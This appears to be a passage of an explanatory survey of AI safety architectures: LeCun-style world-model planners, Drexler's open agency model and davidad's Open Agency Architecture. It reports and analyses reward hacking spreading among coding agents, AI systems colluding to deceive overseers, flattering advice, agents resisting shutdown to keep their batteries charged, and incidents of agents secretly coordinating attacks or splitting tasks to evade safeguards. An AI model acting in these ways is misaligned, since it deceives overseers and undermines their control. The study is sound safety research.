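Assran and colleagues tested the system, without further training, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded behavior. Octo had already learned from more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the full dataset from which they had taken their own 62 hours. The table shows average success rates over ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

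| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough because there were so few attempts. For example, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing boxes than at grasping them, even though it has to grasp a box to pick it up. The advantage over Octo is still large on most tasks.

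They also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. In the one laboratory where they compared it with V-JEPA 2-AC, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. A pick-and-place task of 18 movements would therefore take 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. This gives some support to LeCun's case against generating video. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Cosmos is much larger, with seven billion parameters, and makes each prediction by gradually removing noise, which is slow.

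The system had substantial limits. It planned only one movement ahead, and each movement could cover at most about 13 centimeters, because larger ones were unlike most of the training data. For pick-and-place tasks, people therefore did the long-range planning by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched between them on a fixed timetable. The model also had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move, often without the base of the arm in view, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Assran and colleagues add that errors build up over longer predictions and that people would often find it more natural to state goals in words.

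The system contains very little of LeCun's cost module. It has no intrinsic costs, critic or configurator, and its score is just the distance to the photograph. People can use a photograph to show where things should end up, but not to set limits on what happens along the way. An arm that knocks over a glass outside the picture gets the same score as one that doesn't.

### Larger models and AMI Labs

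Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, extended the approach at Meta with models of up to eight billion parameters. Their training data covers 12 types of robot and about 15,000 hours of video, of which some 6,700 hours come with a record of the actions. They found that the prediction error $L$ falls predictably as the computation used for training, $C$, increases:

$$L(C) = A \, C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E$$

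The constants $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how the error falls, and $E$ is the error that remains however much computation is used. Models with lower error also planned better. In simulation, only models with at least two billion parameters could solve the tasks that involved handling objects and planning beyond the next step. On real robot arms, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident after picking something up, while the larger ones kept it closed. The planner needed only one photograph, showing the final result.

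People still state their wishes as a photograph, and the score is still the distance to it. The model makes a single prediction for each action, so it can't represent something like a 5% risk of flood. LeCun had called it essential for a world model to represent several possible futures. People can at least partly inspect the model's predictions, because Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder that turns them back into pictures.

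Other researchers have worked on goals stated in words. *JEPA Dots* (2026) uses one representation for how the scene changes and another for the instruction, and succeeds in 84.9% of robot tasks overall. Comparable systems built on V-JEPA 2.1, an improved version of Meta's encoder, succeed in about 69%. But *JEPA Dots* generates its actions with a trained network, so it loses some of the appeal of the original design, in which a planner compares predicted outcomes before the robot moves.

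LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris (O'Brien, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). In March 2026, the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of about $4.5 billion (Sacra, *AMI Labs*). It has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine, but its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September that it was still in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

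The architecture's most relevant result so far is a working version of its hierarchy. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that in October, AMI researchers including LeCun and Rabbat released a system in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it subgoals. With three levels, the system's success rate on Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze task, rose from 18% to 73%. The hierarchy addresses the long-range planning that people had to do for V-JEPA 2-AC. But the system now chooses its own intermediate goals, in a representation that people can't read directly, so guardrails would have to apply to those goals too.

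### Byrnes's objection

LeCun's paper devotes many pages to how the agent could learn a world model but only a few sentences to what the intrinsic costs should be. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write costs that would make such an agent controllable or kind, and that the ones LeCun mentions would tend to do the opposite.

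He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, perhaps by charming them or by arranging to recharge without asking. If it dislikes pain or boredom, it has similar reasons to want control over its situation. Leaving these three out would not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and because almost any ambitious goal gives it the same reasons. For example, an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the design.

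The social costs are supposed to counteract this. LeCun doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes suggests a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human praising me right now?" A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it and install it as an intrinsic cost. But an agent could strap people into beds and keep them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they might thank it over and over. That scene could get the highest rating on every question. Byrnes sees no strong reason in the design to think an agent wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

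He identifies two places where the training could fail to generalize to new situations. The first is the frozen network, which has to rate scenes unlike any that people rated. An agent that enjoys films of happy people might start editing its own and find that some odd visual texture sharply raises the network's rating. The second is the critic, which learns from the costs the agent has met so far but has to estimate the costs of untried plans. Even if the intrinsic costs were perfect, the critic could underestimate the cost of some strange plan, and the actor would choose the plan because of that error. This is also model exploitation, but the planner exploits an error in the cost estimate instead of the predicted state.

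Byrnes's example simplifies LeCun's design by using a network that takes video frames as input, whereas LeCun's intrinsic costs take the agent's representation of the world. Using the representation could help if it distinguishes a contented person from a drugged one. But the representation changes as the agent learns, while the costs are supposed to stay fixed, so a cost that once responded to human pain could end up responding to something else. Meta's robot systems avoid this by freezing the encoder that produces the representation, but then the encoder can't learn anything new.

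*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. So it concedes his main point, that the original design doesn't meet them.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun has responded to worries of this kind in talks, articles and social media posts. He mainly argues that objective-driven systems will be safe and steerable because they act to fulfil objectives that people give them, subject to guardrails. This is a good answer for hazards that a sensor can measure, because engineers can write and test a cost function that penalises excessive force or moving a blade quickly near a person. But Byrnes is asking what cost function would protect people's welfare or their control over the agent, and LeCun's argument depends on someone having already written one.

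LeCun also treats safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft or cars safe, in which designers test a system and improve it step by step. The kitchen robot would probably become safer that way. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent that can make plans no tester thought of, because its planner will tend to select plans that exploit mistakes the tests missed. The approach also depends on people being able to correct the agent after a failure, which the agent might resist for the reasons Byrnes gives in his argument about hunger and pain.

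In a *Scientific American* article, LeCun and a co-author argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Byrnes can accept that the two are different, since the agent in his argument seeks control only to help keep its battery charged and has no wish to dominate anyone.

LeCun has also written on Twitter that alignment will be more manageable than many claim, but that any view is speculation until there is a design for human-level AI. He is right that nobody can test the objection properly yet. But he writes in his own paper that the design of the intrinsic costs determines the nature of the agent's behavior, so it is odd to leave them until later. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA have greatly improved the world model, but they include no guardrail costs, so their success is not evidence that such costs would work.

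## Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes a system that works more like a well-run organization. Some AI systems suggest plans, others criticize them, people choose one, and further systems carry out the steps. Drexler prefers this to building an agent like LeCun's, which makes and carries out its own plans and needs guardrails to restrain it.

### From services to agencies

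The idea goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that Drexler (2019) wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At the time, most work on advanced AI was about a single mind with goals. Drexler pointed out that actual AI systems provide services, such as translating a text. Developers could keep adding services until they covered everything people want done, including the development of new services. He called this *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS).

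Drexler thought an AI system with broad knowledge could be safe because broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. A good translation system, for example, needs knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives, but its task is still to take in one piece of text and produce another.

Drexler discussed a well-known example in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer kidnaps people for its experiments. He replied that nobody has a good reason to give an AI system all of cancer research as a single task. Some systems would model cells, others would run experiments or compare funding proposals, and doctors, regulators and patients would keep their present roles.

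Because a single large language model could now translate, write code and draw up plans, Drexler's 2023 version divides the work by role instead of by ability. He says that a model of any capability could fill any role. *Role Architectures* (2023), his follow-up, adds that one model could fill every role, with a different prompt for each.

### Building a factory

Drexler says his model suits tasks such as building a factory. A company that wants to make batteries might write a prompt that gives the factory's purpose, budget and opening date, perhaps with a sketch of an earlier factory. Several generative models respond with, say, 32 plans. Other models then look for faults, with one checking the cost estimates, another the fire risk and a third the effect on a nearby river. The managers choose from a short list that gives each plan's expected costs, benefits and risks.

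Separate agents carry out the plan. One orders steel and another schedules the contractors, each with its own budget and deadline, and neither has the job of getting the factory built by whatever means necessary. Monitoring systems track spending, milestones and regulations and report to the managers, who can revise the plan if the foundations cost more than expected.

This design has no single world model and no single score $U$. The predictions come from whatever models the critics use. The managers don't have to say how many dollars a clean river is worth, because the short list only has to leave out plans that some other plan beats on every count. (The Open Agency Architecture of davidad, by contrast, has an explicit world model and formal proofs.)

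But a person's choice of plan gives the system very little information. Picking one plan out of 32 conveys $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. A commenter on Drexler's post pointed out that even a choice among four billion plans conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan is thousands of bytes long. Nearly everything else in the plan has to come from the prompt, the critics and the models' training. The commenter suggested asking people to compare plans repeatedly, since each comparison can add another bit.

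The models that present the plans could also manipulate the choice. Suppose a plan is worth $V = 100$ if the managers adopt it and nothing if they don't. A frank description has a 60% chance of persuading them and a flattering one 90%. If training rewards a model for the results of its advice, its expected score is

$$P(\text{managers accept}) \times V$$

and flattery raises it from 60 to 90. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler would instead reward the model for the value of the plan *given that* people adopt it. That is 100 either way, so flattery gains nothing. The change doesn't help if the evaluators have overestimated $V$, so model exploitation is still possible. Drexler also warns that companies competing for customers may prefer the flattering adviser.

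### Agents and agencies compared

Drexler contrasts the two designs on four standard problems of AI safety.

| Problem | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (whether people can correct the system) | It may defend its goals against change | People change the goal by changing the prompt |
| Interpretability | Its plans may stay hidden inside it | Plans have to be written out, because other systems carry them out |
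| Power seeking | Open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power | Each task has limits on time and money |
| Alignment | People may get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals | People go on directing and developing many systems |

In a comment, Drexler accepts that models may exchange messages nobody can interpret while they develop and test proposals, provided that the final plan names concrete actions and comes with an explanation that stands up to scrutiny. This standard is sensible, but a manager could understand each of ten thousand steps in a plan and still miss their combined effect. The SmartVault's planner could hide the use of a fake diamond in such a plan, and the critics would have to find it.

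One commenter thought the table unfair to single agents. Developers can give a single agent a budget and a deadline too, and make it write out its plans. LeCun's agent also consists of several modules. Much of the right-hand column is therefore good practice for any design. However, a single agent can't provide a step between planning and acting in which someone else decides.

### The argument about collusion

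A proposer and a critic that are both much smarter than the managers might cooperate to deceive them. Many researchers have dismissed systems of mutual checks for this reason. Drexler answered them in the 2019 report, in the 2022 post *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He treats the systems as untrustworthy and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy.

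| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many do | use many proposers and critics |
| it works even when some refuse | one refusal ruins it | let any critic expose a bad plan |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict | train them differently and reward critics for finding faults |
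| they can communicate freely | information flows through a few channels | connect only the parts that need it |
| they meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little | start every task with a fixed model that has no memory of the last |
| they all know these facts | they don't | give each system only the information its task requires |

Drexler thinks developers would want most of the right-hand column anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. He claims only that designers can create conditions in which collusion fails. An example of AI systems colluding therefore counts against this claim only if those conditions were in place.

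*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues the opposite, that AI systems with different goals could work together without any loyalty to one another. If two systems would each prefer an even chance of controlling the future to being switched off, both gain by working together against the people who might switch them off. Conflicting goals are therefore not enough to prevent collusion. The critic also has to gain more by exposing the plan than by joining it, or the two systems must have no way to strike a deal. Drexler's other conditions are meant to prevent such a deal, and I expect them to work better on short, separate tasks than on a project like a factory, which takes years and needs monitors that remember what happened last month.

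The conditions also conflict with other parts of the proposal. Using one model for every role is inexpensive, but then the proposer and critic share a history. A system with information only about its own task also can't assess whether the whole plan is harmful. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that exploited this by splitting a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get past their safeguards.

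### Critics that make the same mistakes

Critics can fail together without any collusion. Suppose each of five critics misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it in $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%, of cases. Now suppose that half the time they think so much alike that they all give the same verdict. The probability that they all miss the flaw becomes

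$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^5 \approx 10\%$$

and no number of extra critics of this kind will bring it below 10%.

Real models do make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

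Choosing models from different companies is a limited safeguard against shared errors. In the first collection, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement between two models, while an increase of one standard deviation in the accuracy of either added more than 5. More accurate models had errors that coincided more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

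The researchers also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. They also underrated more accurate models by rejecting right answers to questions they got wrong. A critic in an open agency could make both errors, and the second would make the factory's managers miss some of their best plans.

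These results are evidence against assuming that different models are independent, but they don't show how large the problem would be for an agency. Some wrong answers on a multiple-choice test are more plausible than others, and nobody had asked these models to look for flaws in a plan or rewarded them for finding any. Shared mistakes are also weak evidence about whether models would deliberately collude.

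### Agents that copy each other's cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that can see each other's work, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returns the expected answer for that one test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or stop and report the problem.

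When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, and an automatic check labeled submissions "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, which had no "accepted" labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

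This looks bad for any system built from many agents, but the teams lacked most of Drexler's conditions. In 14 of the 17 experiments every agent was a copy of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Team members typically shared a record, and no agent had a reward for exposing a cheat. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what happens when designers leave the conditions out, and some of them bear on particular conditions:

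- **Memory.** Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. This fits Drexler's advice to start each task without a memory of the last.
- **Different models.** Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other OpenAI models did copy it, though not equally often. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a designer can't pick a reliable critic by its brand.
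- **Separate critics.** In one experiment a reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 cheat in 172. It was a copy of the same model as the workers, so here a change of role was enough. The cheats were fairly easy to spot in the code, however, which a flaw in a factory plan might not be.

Cheating spread despite the reviewer's success. Of the workers that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 34% cheated anyway. Drexler's design discards most proposals, so this result suggests that it should also hide the discarded ones from other agents. Vaid proposes testing whether that works.

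The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest agent posted one in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat already recorded as accepted. A critic in an open agency should therefore report before anyone approves the plan.

The experiments didn't test whether agents would conspire to deceive a supervisor, which is different from copying a teammate's trick. Some recent incidents come closer to conspiracy. Anderson reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and that Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In each case the agents came from a single developer. He concludes that agents that behave safely individually often don't do so in groups.

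### Other objections and replies

Commenters on Drexler's post doubted that a process involving people could act fast enough, especially against a hostile AI. Another commenter replied that AI systems could do the evaluating, using a model of what people prefer, so that no person has to approve each step. That solves the speed problem by removing people from the process. Drexler's own answer, from 2019, is better, though it works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw. People can choose a strategy at leisure and let fast systems act within it, as governments spend years on nuclear plans that call for an immediate response.

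The same defender estimated that all the cross-checking would take 10 to 20 times the hardware, and thought companies would pay for it wherever they are accountable for harm. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was less hopeful. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one. Drexler expects senior people to hold on to their authority, but companies that wait for their decisions could lose business to competitors that don't. Anthropic expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where agents win on speed or cost.

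Ngo also argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He gave his own essay as an example, since he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing every part of it. Drexler's later version allows a highly capable model in any role, which avoids the problem of combining weak services but makes it harder to ensure that each part is safe. Nate Soares has objected that all of the danger could then come from a single part. Drexler replies that his argument about collusion never assumed weak parts.

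Another worry is that the parts will compete for larger budgets even if each is mostly well-behaved. The defender answered that logs would expose any model that lied and people would stop using it, but the objector had already granted that no single part would lie. A department can give honest reasons for more money every year, and the organization can still end up serving its departments. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) adds that AI services may be naturally better at measurable aims such as profit than at vague ones such as acting responsibly. Budget requests based on measurable aims would be easier to defend.

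Organizations can also resist a change of goals. A commenter cited corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies as systems with many parts whose goals are notoriously hard to change. An ant colony doesn't need a will to resist change, and neither would an agency whose monitors, budgets and contracts had all developed around its old goal. Drexler argued in a 2019 report that it is circular to claim a diffuse system would act to turn itself into an agent, since it would have to be an agent already. That is a fair reply to the idea that a system could develop a will of its own, but it doesn't rule out this kind of resistance. The report lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior as a subject for further study.

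### Today's products

Drexler noted in 2023 that people already use AI in roughly this way when they ask for several travel plans, choose one and have a system make the bookings. Current teams of coding agents divide up much larger jobs, and some include a separate reviewer, but the agents are much less independent of one another than the parts in Drexler's model. A typical team runs copies of one company's AI model, shares a code repository and often a memory, and treats work as finished when it passes automatic tests. The agent that plans a change often also makes it.

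Some of these problems would be easy to fix. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and making sure warnings arrive before the code is accepted. Using critics from several developers would be harder, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest a team should measure how often those critics are wrong on the same cases before relying on them.

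## davidad's Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which davidad published in December 2022, introduced the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) as a possible way to build an AI system that could end the "acute risk period", in which somebody might cause a catastrophe with AI, without causing one itself. The OAA takes its name and many of its broad ideas from Drexler. In Drexler's model, critics look for flaws in a plan and managers decide whether to trust it, whereas the OAA requires a mathematical proof that the plan is safe.

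He called the post an early draft, and most readers know the plan from Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which he proofread. The plan relies on systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It has four steps:

1. People and AI systems write a formal model of the world and a list of requirements.
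2. A planner searches for a policy inside the model, and a checker proves how likely the policy is to meet the requirements.
3. People examine the result.
4. They deploy the policy for a limited time, and it trains narrower agents to do the work.

In March 2024 davidad added a note saying that his thesis for a British research programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely superseded the draft.

### Writing the model and the requirements

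Language models called *modellers* write much of the formal model, piece by piece, from scientific papers and data. People review each piece, as programmers review one another's code. Some modellers look for trajectories that the model allows but that would surprise people, such as a reservoir that refills overnight without rain. An agenda-setting system recommends what to work on next.

The model describes the world at several scales. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a robot carrying out a chemistry experiment. The model has to include the chemistry to make sure that nothing explodes, but it usually wouldn't need to simulate molecules if the robot were only sweeping the floor.

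*Elicitors* are language models that help people state their wishes in the world model's formal language. Each wish becomes a *desideratum*, such as "nobody's risk of death goes up". Most desiderata forbid something, though a few describe the task. Some elicitors look for trajectories that meet every desideratum stated so far but that people would still hate. When they find one, people know that a desideratum is missing.

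ReQueST also shows people predicted futures, but it trains the planner's score on their ratings. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad wants to use such reactions only to discover forgotten requirements, so that a plan doesn't score higher just because its predicted future looks good. In the SmartVault, people could rate only the camera footage. In davidad's architecture, they could require that the diamond itself stay in the vault, because they wrote the model and know which part of its state represents the diamond.

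One *version-control system* tracks each change to the model, who has approved it, and where people have agreed to disagree. A second does the same for preferences, which may need rewriting when the model changes. For example, if modellers replace the reservoir's single water level with separate levels for two basins, a desideratum about "the water level" becomes ambiguous.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

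The world models described so far give each possible next state a single probability. In OAA, the model takes a state and an action and returns a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions over the next state:

$$T : S \times A \to \mathcal{C}(S)$$

A second function gives what the sensors would show in each state. Credal sets represent *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can justify a single probability. Suppose a flood still counts as a loss of 1,000, but the town's hydrologists disagree about how fast rain runs off the hills and can agree only on a range for each plan's flood risk.

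| Plan | Worth | Flood risk | Best-case score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1–4% | 90 | 60 |
| B | 130 | 5–10% | 80 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 0.2–0.6% | 88 | **84** |

The planner compares the plans by their worst cases:

$$\text{best plan} = \arg\max_{\text{plan}} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\,U(\tau)\,]$$

C wins easily, with 84. In the original example, the hydrologists had in effect committed to the lowest figure in each range, and A won by two points.

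The sets are convex, so if a set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. The expected score of a mixture lies between the scores of its parts, so the worst case is always at an extreme, and here the planner only has to check the two ends of each range.

Credal sets are also a defence against model exploitation, because a plan that must satisfy every model in the set fails if even one of them predicts the harm. A commenter on davidad's post summarized the hope as being that some model in the set will reveal any trick a hostile AI tries to get past people.

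The same commenter thought much of the difficulty was hidden in the choice of this set, which has to be wide enough to expose tricks but narrow enough that some useful policy is still acceptable. In the reservoir example, C was the only plan that met the 0.5% limit the town had considered for the probability of a flood. Now no plan meets it, because C's risk could be as high as 0.6%. The town would have to narrow the range with better data, relax its limit, or go without a plan. According to the commenter, davidad agreed that a small example should be able to demonstrate a good compromise, and had it on his to-do list.

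The mathematics comes from work on imprecise probability, most recently Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*. For OAA, davidad needs only its treatment of credal sets. He leaves out an extension that also covers agents that are part of the world they reason about, because he expects policies based on it to fail conservative safety requirements.

With the model in place, the remaining definitions are short. A desideratum is a function that gives each trajectory a number, which is 0 if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. A policy, $\pi$, takes the observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A *proof certificate* shows that the policy meets the desiderata with at least some probability $p$, whichever distribution in the set is right:

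$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; P(\text{every desideratum is met} \mid \pi) \ge p$$

If "no flood" were the only desideratum, the best certificate for plan C would have $p = 0.994$.

### Finding a policy and checking it

The search starts with strategies suggested by language models and improves them by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Meanwhile, a *verified simulator* searches for ways the current policy could go wrong. It uses branch and bound, which divides the possible situations into regions and calculates how bad the outcome could be in each. It sets aside the regions that are clearly safe and divides the rest again.

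An AI system can suggest which region to divide next. A poor suggestion wastes time but can't make a false bound provable, so davidad is willing to let very capable, untrusted systems help with the proofs. He also doubts that they could use such suggestions to coordinate. He accepts Drexler's argument that good design can prevent collusion, but only for large groups of systems. With two systems, he expects collusion to become almost certain as they grow more intelligent.

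The search produces several policies because stakeholders weigh the desiderata differently. A *bargaining solver* calculates how good each policy would be for each stakeholder and selects a compromise that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

A *model checker* then tries to prove bounds on how the policy will behave. People don't have to follow the proof, because a program small enough for them to verify checks its certificate. Above all, they have to understand the model and the desiderata. In his list of problems, davidad argues that this is far more realistic than asking them to check the plan, because scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints. Managers in Drexler's version can't substitute this for checking the plan.

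Davidad accepts that a useful neural network will always contain more than people can understand. He proposes passing what AI systems learn about the world through a model that people do understand, and discarding whatever doesn't fit. He thinks this could work for a world model but not for a policy. In Go, for example, anyone can learn the rules, but the best programs play in ways that nobody fully understands.

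A proof also covers more situations than a test. A policy that behaved well in training might behave badly in a situation that training left out. A proof over the whole world model would rule out the bad behavior, whatever its cause, in every situation the model describes.

### Review and deployment

In the third step, stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then vote on whether to deploy it. They can also have researchers attack the policy or study its internal workings. Kolly and Segerie say this may be unnecessary if the model checking works, but davidad expects at least one stakeholder to insist on it.

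The deployed policy makes only high-level decisions. It writes reward functions for narrow agents, which might write a program, move a robot arm or talk to a patient. These agents train in simulators that cover a small part of the world model in more detail. Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of perhaps a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. Designers can also confine an agent to one place, or require several agents to agree before any acts, as with the flight computers on an airliner. Separate components combine the readings of many sensors, which makes it harder for a faulty or dishonest one to mislead the rest. If the policy malfunctions, people can delete it and repeat the earlier steps.

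The checker examines the top-level policy before the narrow agents exist, so its certificate is only as reliable as the model's predictions of what those agents will do.

### Can people write a good enough model?

The plan depends on four hypotheses, all of which davidad considers plausible. He thinks that if one is false, people would find out before deployment, so the project would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

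The *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can build a model accurate enough to end the acute risk period and still understand all of it. davidad finds this much more plausible than extracting the knowledge from a trained network, as ARC hopes to do. He expects the modellers mostly to consolidate existing science, while the planner supplies the new engineering.

Kolly and Segerie also thought the world model would need to cover only quantum chemistry and phenomena at larger scales. It could leave out particle physics, they argued, because a policy cautious enough to pass the check would not interfere with the experiments at CERN.

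A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry objected to the word "only". In 2023, simulating a cube of material one nanometre across could occupy hundreds of processors for days, and simulations still couldn't reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Another commenter replied that an AI system would build a specialized model for such problems, as DeepMind did for protein structures with AlphaFold. The first commenter also argued that if the planner invents a machine that depends on a subtle physical effect, the model has to represent that effect accurately before anyone can check the machine.

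Credal sets partly address this problem. If modellers know that they understand an effect poorly, they can give it a wide range, and a plan that depends on it will then fail the check. This makes the system less useful but no less safe. However, as Kolly and Segerie acknowledge, a credal set gives no protection against possibilities that nobody has considered, and I think that is the main reason to doubt the hypothesis.

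One commenter gave an example from computer security, a guarantee that a screen reliably shows which program is running, and wondered whether even this modest guarantee would require the model to include every undiscovered flaw in the computer. Another replied that training could penalize any action unless the model can show that it doesn't exploit a flaw, which would push the policy toward simple actions that are easy to verify. The first commenter doubted that anyone would soon manage this for an AI system that does useful work.

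Kolly and Segerie thought it was unclear how much of human civilization the model would have to include. A commenter on their post guessed that davidad would accept a coarse account of economics and politics, since the desiderata mainly concern physical harm, but remained doubtful without a convincing prototype. In his list, davidad asks for a model that treats human decisions as highly uncertain. The score would penalize a policy for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. With a precise model of people, the planner might keep the world on that course by controlling them. He argues that if the model allows for almost any human decision, the best way to limit the change is to leave people alone.

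A commenter asked how he would measure such a change, given that any useful action has side effects that spread. The list gives no definition. The commenter also worried about AI systems that could talk people into anything. In reply, davidad said that such a system would output only a policy and a proof, with no arguments about what is right. He conceded that someone could deliberately add a detailed model of how people respond to language, and that the resulting policy would probably involve trying to persuade them. He considers this misuse, to be prevented by governing who can run such systems.

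The hypothesis also requires people to understand the model, and the mathematics makes that harder. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the main series of texts on infra-Bayesianism, and they knew of no simulation that had used infra-Bayesianism. The model also needs a formal language that can combine many kinds of scientific theory, which davidad hoped to build with category theory, the mathematical study of structures through their relations. Kolly and Segerie recommended solving these two problems before going far into the rest of the plan, because researchers can work on them separately.

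### Is a short list of requirements enough?

According to the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, people can find a set of understandable requirements that a policy can meet and that, if met, would make human survival very likely. The name refers to deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties and prohibitions. By analogy, you can know that your hearing is safe without understanding music, as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. Lakin's *Safety First* expresses the same idea by claiming that safety is separable from "full alignment", in which an AI system would pursue everything people value.

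davidad favours written rules because people's informal judgments are inconsistent and because laws, which are partly formal, seem to have greatly reduced the harm people do. He also wants a few positive requirements, for example that everyone can keep at least their previous standard of living.

A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* took the opposite view, that no finite list of rules would guarantee survival and that following one could lead to a dystopia. Kolly and Segerie think the 80-decibel rule might be enough for a few weeks, but worry that relying on a partial list for decades could be risky when the policy has so much influence. In the comments on *Safety First*, one reader agreed that keeping people alive is much easier than satisfying them, and compared it to a zoo's manual for orangutans, but would still ask a language model whether people would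 dislike a plan. When someone suggested a similar addition to OAA, davidad liked it, provided that the formal guardrails stayed.

### Boundaries

davidad thinks the most promising source of desiderata is the idea of a *boundary* between a living thing and its surroundings. He hopes that people would, on reflection, endorse the principle of respecting boundaries, and that this principle also implies not killing everyone.

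The formal definition comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the world at each moment $t$ into four parts: the environment $E_t$, the inside of the living thing $V_t$, and a boundary with a passive part $P_t$, through which it perceives, and an active part $A_t$, through which it acts. If the boundary is intact, the environment can affect the inside only by way of perception. Critch measures how far this fails with a quantity he calls *infiltration*:

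$$I\,(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} \, ; \, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t)$$

Infiltration is the information that the environment gives about a living thing's next state and action, beyond what the living thing's present state and perceptions already give. It is zero for a perfect boundary. If you see a knife and step back, the knife has affected you through your eyes, and infiltration stays at zero. If the knife goes into your arm, it affects you directly and infiltration rises. A desideratum could then require a policy to keep infiltration low for every person.

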